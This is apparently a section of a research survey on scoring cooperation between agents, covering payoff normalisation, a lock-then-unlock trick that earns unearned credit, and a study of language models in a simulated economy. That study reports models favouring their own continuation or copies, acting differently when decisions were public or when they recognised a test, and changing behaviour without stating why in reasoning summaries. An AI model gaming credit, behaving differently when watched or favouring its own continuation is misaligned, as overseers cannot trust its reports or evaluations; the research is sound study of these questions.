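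Dividing each agent's scores by the range of its possible returns would bring the balance back to zero. But if one agent can lose at most one coin in a game and another can lose fifty, the first agent's one coin would then count as much as the second's fifty. Dividing by an average distorts scores in other ways. Eccles and colleagues divide the imitator's penalty by its mean over a batch of experience, so the same difference in niceness brings a larger penalty in a batch where most differences are small.

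Logarithms are another option. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use them because maximising a plain total can demand extreme sacrifices. In their example, it could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, whose gain would be greater than the donor's loss. Their agents instead maximise

$$\log u_i+\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\log u_j,$$

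where $u_i$ is the agent's own payoff and $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to others. Multiplying one agent's payoffs by ten now adds the same constant, $\log 10$, to every outcome, so it doesn't affect anyone's choice.

However, the result now depends on where the payoff scale starts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation is stable if

$$\alpha\ge\frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}.$$

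With logarithms of the payoffs $T=6$, $R=4$, $P=2$ and $S=1$, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.29. Adding 9 to every payoff raises this threshold to 0.55, although it doesn't change what a self-interested player prefers. Without logarithms, the threshold is 0.67 before and after the addition, but it drops to 0.07 if the other player's payoffs are ten times as large. Taking logarithms removes the dependence on scale but makes the threshold depend on the zero point.

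Some uses of the score avoid the problem, because multiplying the recipient's rewards by ten never turns help into harm or changes which of two actions helps that recipient more. But balancing one agent's return against another's requires an exchange rate, and it is better to state that rate openly than to hide it in a normalisation. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, but acknowledge there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

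### Causing a problem and then solving it

An agent can earn a high cooperation score by getting another agent out of trouble that the first agent caused. Suppose the recipient will get 10 points at step 20 if its door is open. The actor locks the door at step 0 and opens it at step 15, so the recipient gets the same 10 points it would have had anyway.

Let $\gamma$ be 0.96, and suppose the actor's habit is to leave doors as it finds them. Locking the door when the 10 points are 20 steps away lowers the recipient's expected return by $10\times0.96^{20}=4.4$. Opening it at step 15, when the points are only 5 steps away, raises the expected return by $10\times0.96^{5}=8.2$. The total depends on how the two scores are added.

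| Method of adding | Locking | Opening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount each score back to step 0 | −4.4 | +4.4 | 0 |
| Running balance without discounting (Zhou and colleagues) | −4.4 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Fading memory with $\lambda=0.95$ (Eccles and colleagues) | −2.0 | +8.2 | +6.1 |

Discounting each score back to step 0 reveals the trick, because the scores then add up to the change in the recipient's return over the whole episode. The running balance gives the actor credit because the 10 points are discounted less when they are closer. Fading memory gives it even more credit because the earlier harm has faded more than the later help. A recipient that reciprocates based on either total will reward the actor for a rescue that left the recipient no better off. No experiment seems to have tested whether agents learn to do this.

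Even the correct sum fails if the actor always locks the door. Suppose it locks the door at step 0 and opens it at step 15 half the time. Locking scores 0 because the on-policy baseline already includes it. Discounted back to step 0, opening the door scores +2.2 (+4.1 at step 15) and leaving it locked scores −2.2. The total averages zero over many episodes, but any single episode that ends with an open door looks like a favour.

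An observer can avoid crediting an actor for opening a door it locked by comparing the whole episode with one in which the actor never touches the door. An actor that habitually locks the door and one that locks it once then both score 0 if they open it in time. This comparison needs a reference policy that covers every step of the episode. It also prevents another kind of manipulation, which is possible when the baseline quickly follows an opponent's latest behaviour.

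### Two reasons to help

An agent may cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because it expects repayment or because it cares about the other player's points. Its effect on the other player's return is the same in both cases. But the two motives lead to different choices in a final round, when the other player can no longer respond.

| Agent | Partner can respond later | Partner can't respond |
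|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its own points and expects repayment | Cooperates | Defects |
| Values the partner's points as much as its own | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, call the wish for repayment an instrumental motive and concern for the partner an other-regarding one. They propose four kinds of experiment for separating the two on the basis of behaviour alone:

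1. Change only how well cooperation pays, for example by telling a model that future partners will see its decisions. If it then behaves differently, it has instrumental motives.
2. Let the model give its partner something with little further use, such as a more enjoyable task instead of money. If it makes this sacrifice in a single meeting, that suggests concern for the partner.
3. Describe the partner differently without changing what cooperation could earn. A change in behaviour is evidence of other-regarding motives, but no change proves nothing.
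4. Change the partner in a way that does affect what cooperation could earn. If the model's behaviour stays the same, instrumental motives are unlikely. If it changes, either motive could be responsible.

Perrault and Wilder tried these designs on three language models in a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits per round for upkeep, and was told it would shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between packages that set the work and pay for itself and another model.

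GPT Sol 5.6 showed both motives. It often accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 extra credits to another model described as its "continuation". It almost never did so when the other model was called a "fork" and the rest of the description was the same. Self-interest can't easily explain this difference. But GPT Sol 5.6 also gave other models' credits more weight when its decisions were public. GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture.

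Claude Fable 5.1 valued a credit for almost any partner as much as one for itself, and making its decisions public changed little. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental. But it was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner was said to spend spare credits on video games. It also began to favour its own copies when told it was in a repeated evaluation scored on average credits.

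These results may not carry over to other settings. Perrault and Wilder stress that framing the task differently can change the models' behaviour dramatically. Some models also recognised that the economy was a test, and GLM 5.3 mentioned this in 19% of the baseline responses the researchers checked. Such experiments are still needed even when a model's stated reasons are available, because GPT Sol 5.6 changed its behaviour in several settings while its reasoning summaries contained little or no explanation.

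Measuring how much an action helped doesn't require knowing the motive, although people do consider intentions when they judge help. Motives matter more for predicting whether the help will continue. The same kind of experiment would work with trained agents in Coins or Cleanup. For example, an experimenter could hide the actor's moves from its partner, let the actor learn that they are hidden, and check whether the actor's influence on the partner's return falls.

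### Rewards and interests

A recipient's reward may be a poor guide to what is good for it. Suppose an agent earns points from an apple tree but sometimes wanders off and misses a few apples. Another agent locks it in with the tree, which raises its return. The table gives the recipient's empowerment in bits, assuming that when the door is open, it chooses among four places with equal probability and always reaches the one it chooses.

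| | Expected return | Places it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 8 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Locked in with the tree | 10 | 1 | 0 bits |

Locking the door counts as help if the score uses expected return, and as harm if it uses empowerment. For a simple game-playing program, there may be no fact about which score is right. But for a person, losing the freedom to leave could easily matter more than two apples.

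Empowerment can be measured without knowing the recipient's rewards, but it can't replace them. Giving the recipient an apple would leave its empowerment unchanged if the apple didn't affect where the recipient could go. Yang and colleagues' joint objective also shows that protecting people's control over their surroundings can reduce the rewards they get.

Designers may also choose rewards, such as the curiosity bonuses in Value of Interaction, for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's welfare. Helping an agent collect these bonuses may help the team learn, but it doesn't obviously benefit the agent in any other way.

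It is hard to say what a language model's reward should be. Perrault and Wilder point out that a model can't receive money and might not want it, so they used fictional credits and tasks that models seemed to prefer. GPT Sol 5.6 was willing to give up credits to do rote data annotation instead of more open-ended work such as tutoring, and its reasoning summaries described annotation as easier or more reliable. This preference is stable enough for an experiment, but it doesn't show whether a model benefits when another agent does the tutoring for it.

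An observer who is unsure of a recipient's interests can calculate the score with several plausible value functions, much as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do for an actor that doesn't know what others want. An action that scores above zero on all of them is probably helpful. If some scores are positive and others negative, as they are for the locked door, the observer has to decide which interests matter before calling the action help.
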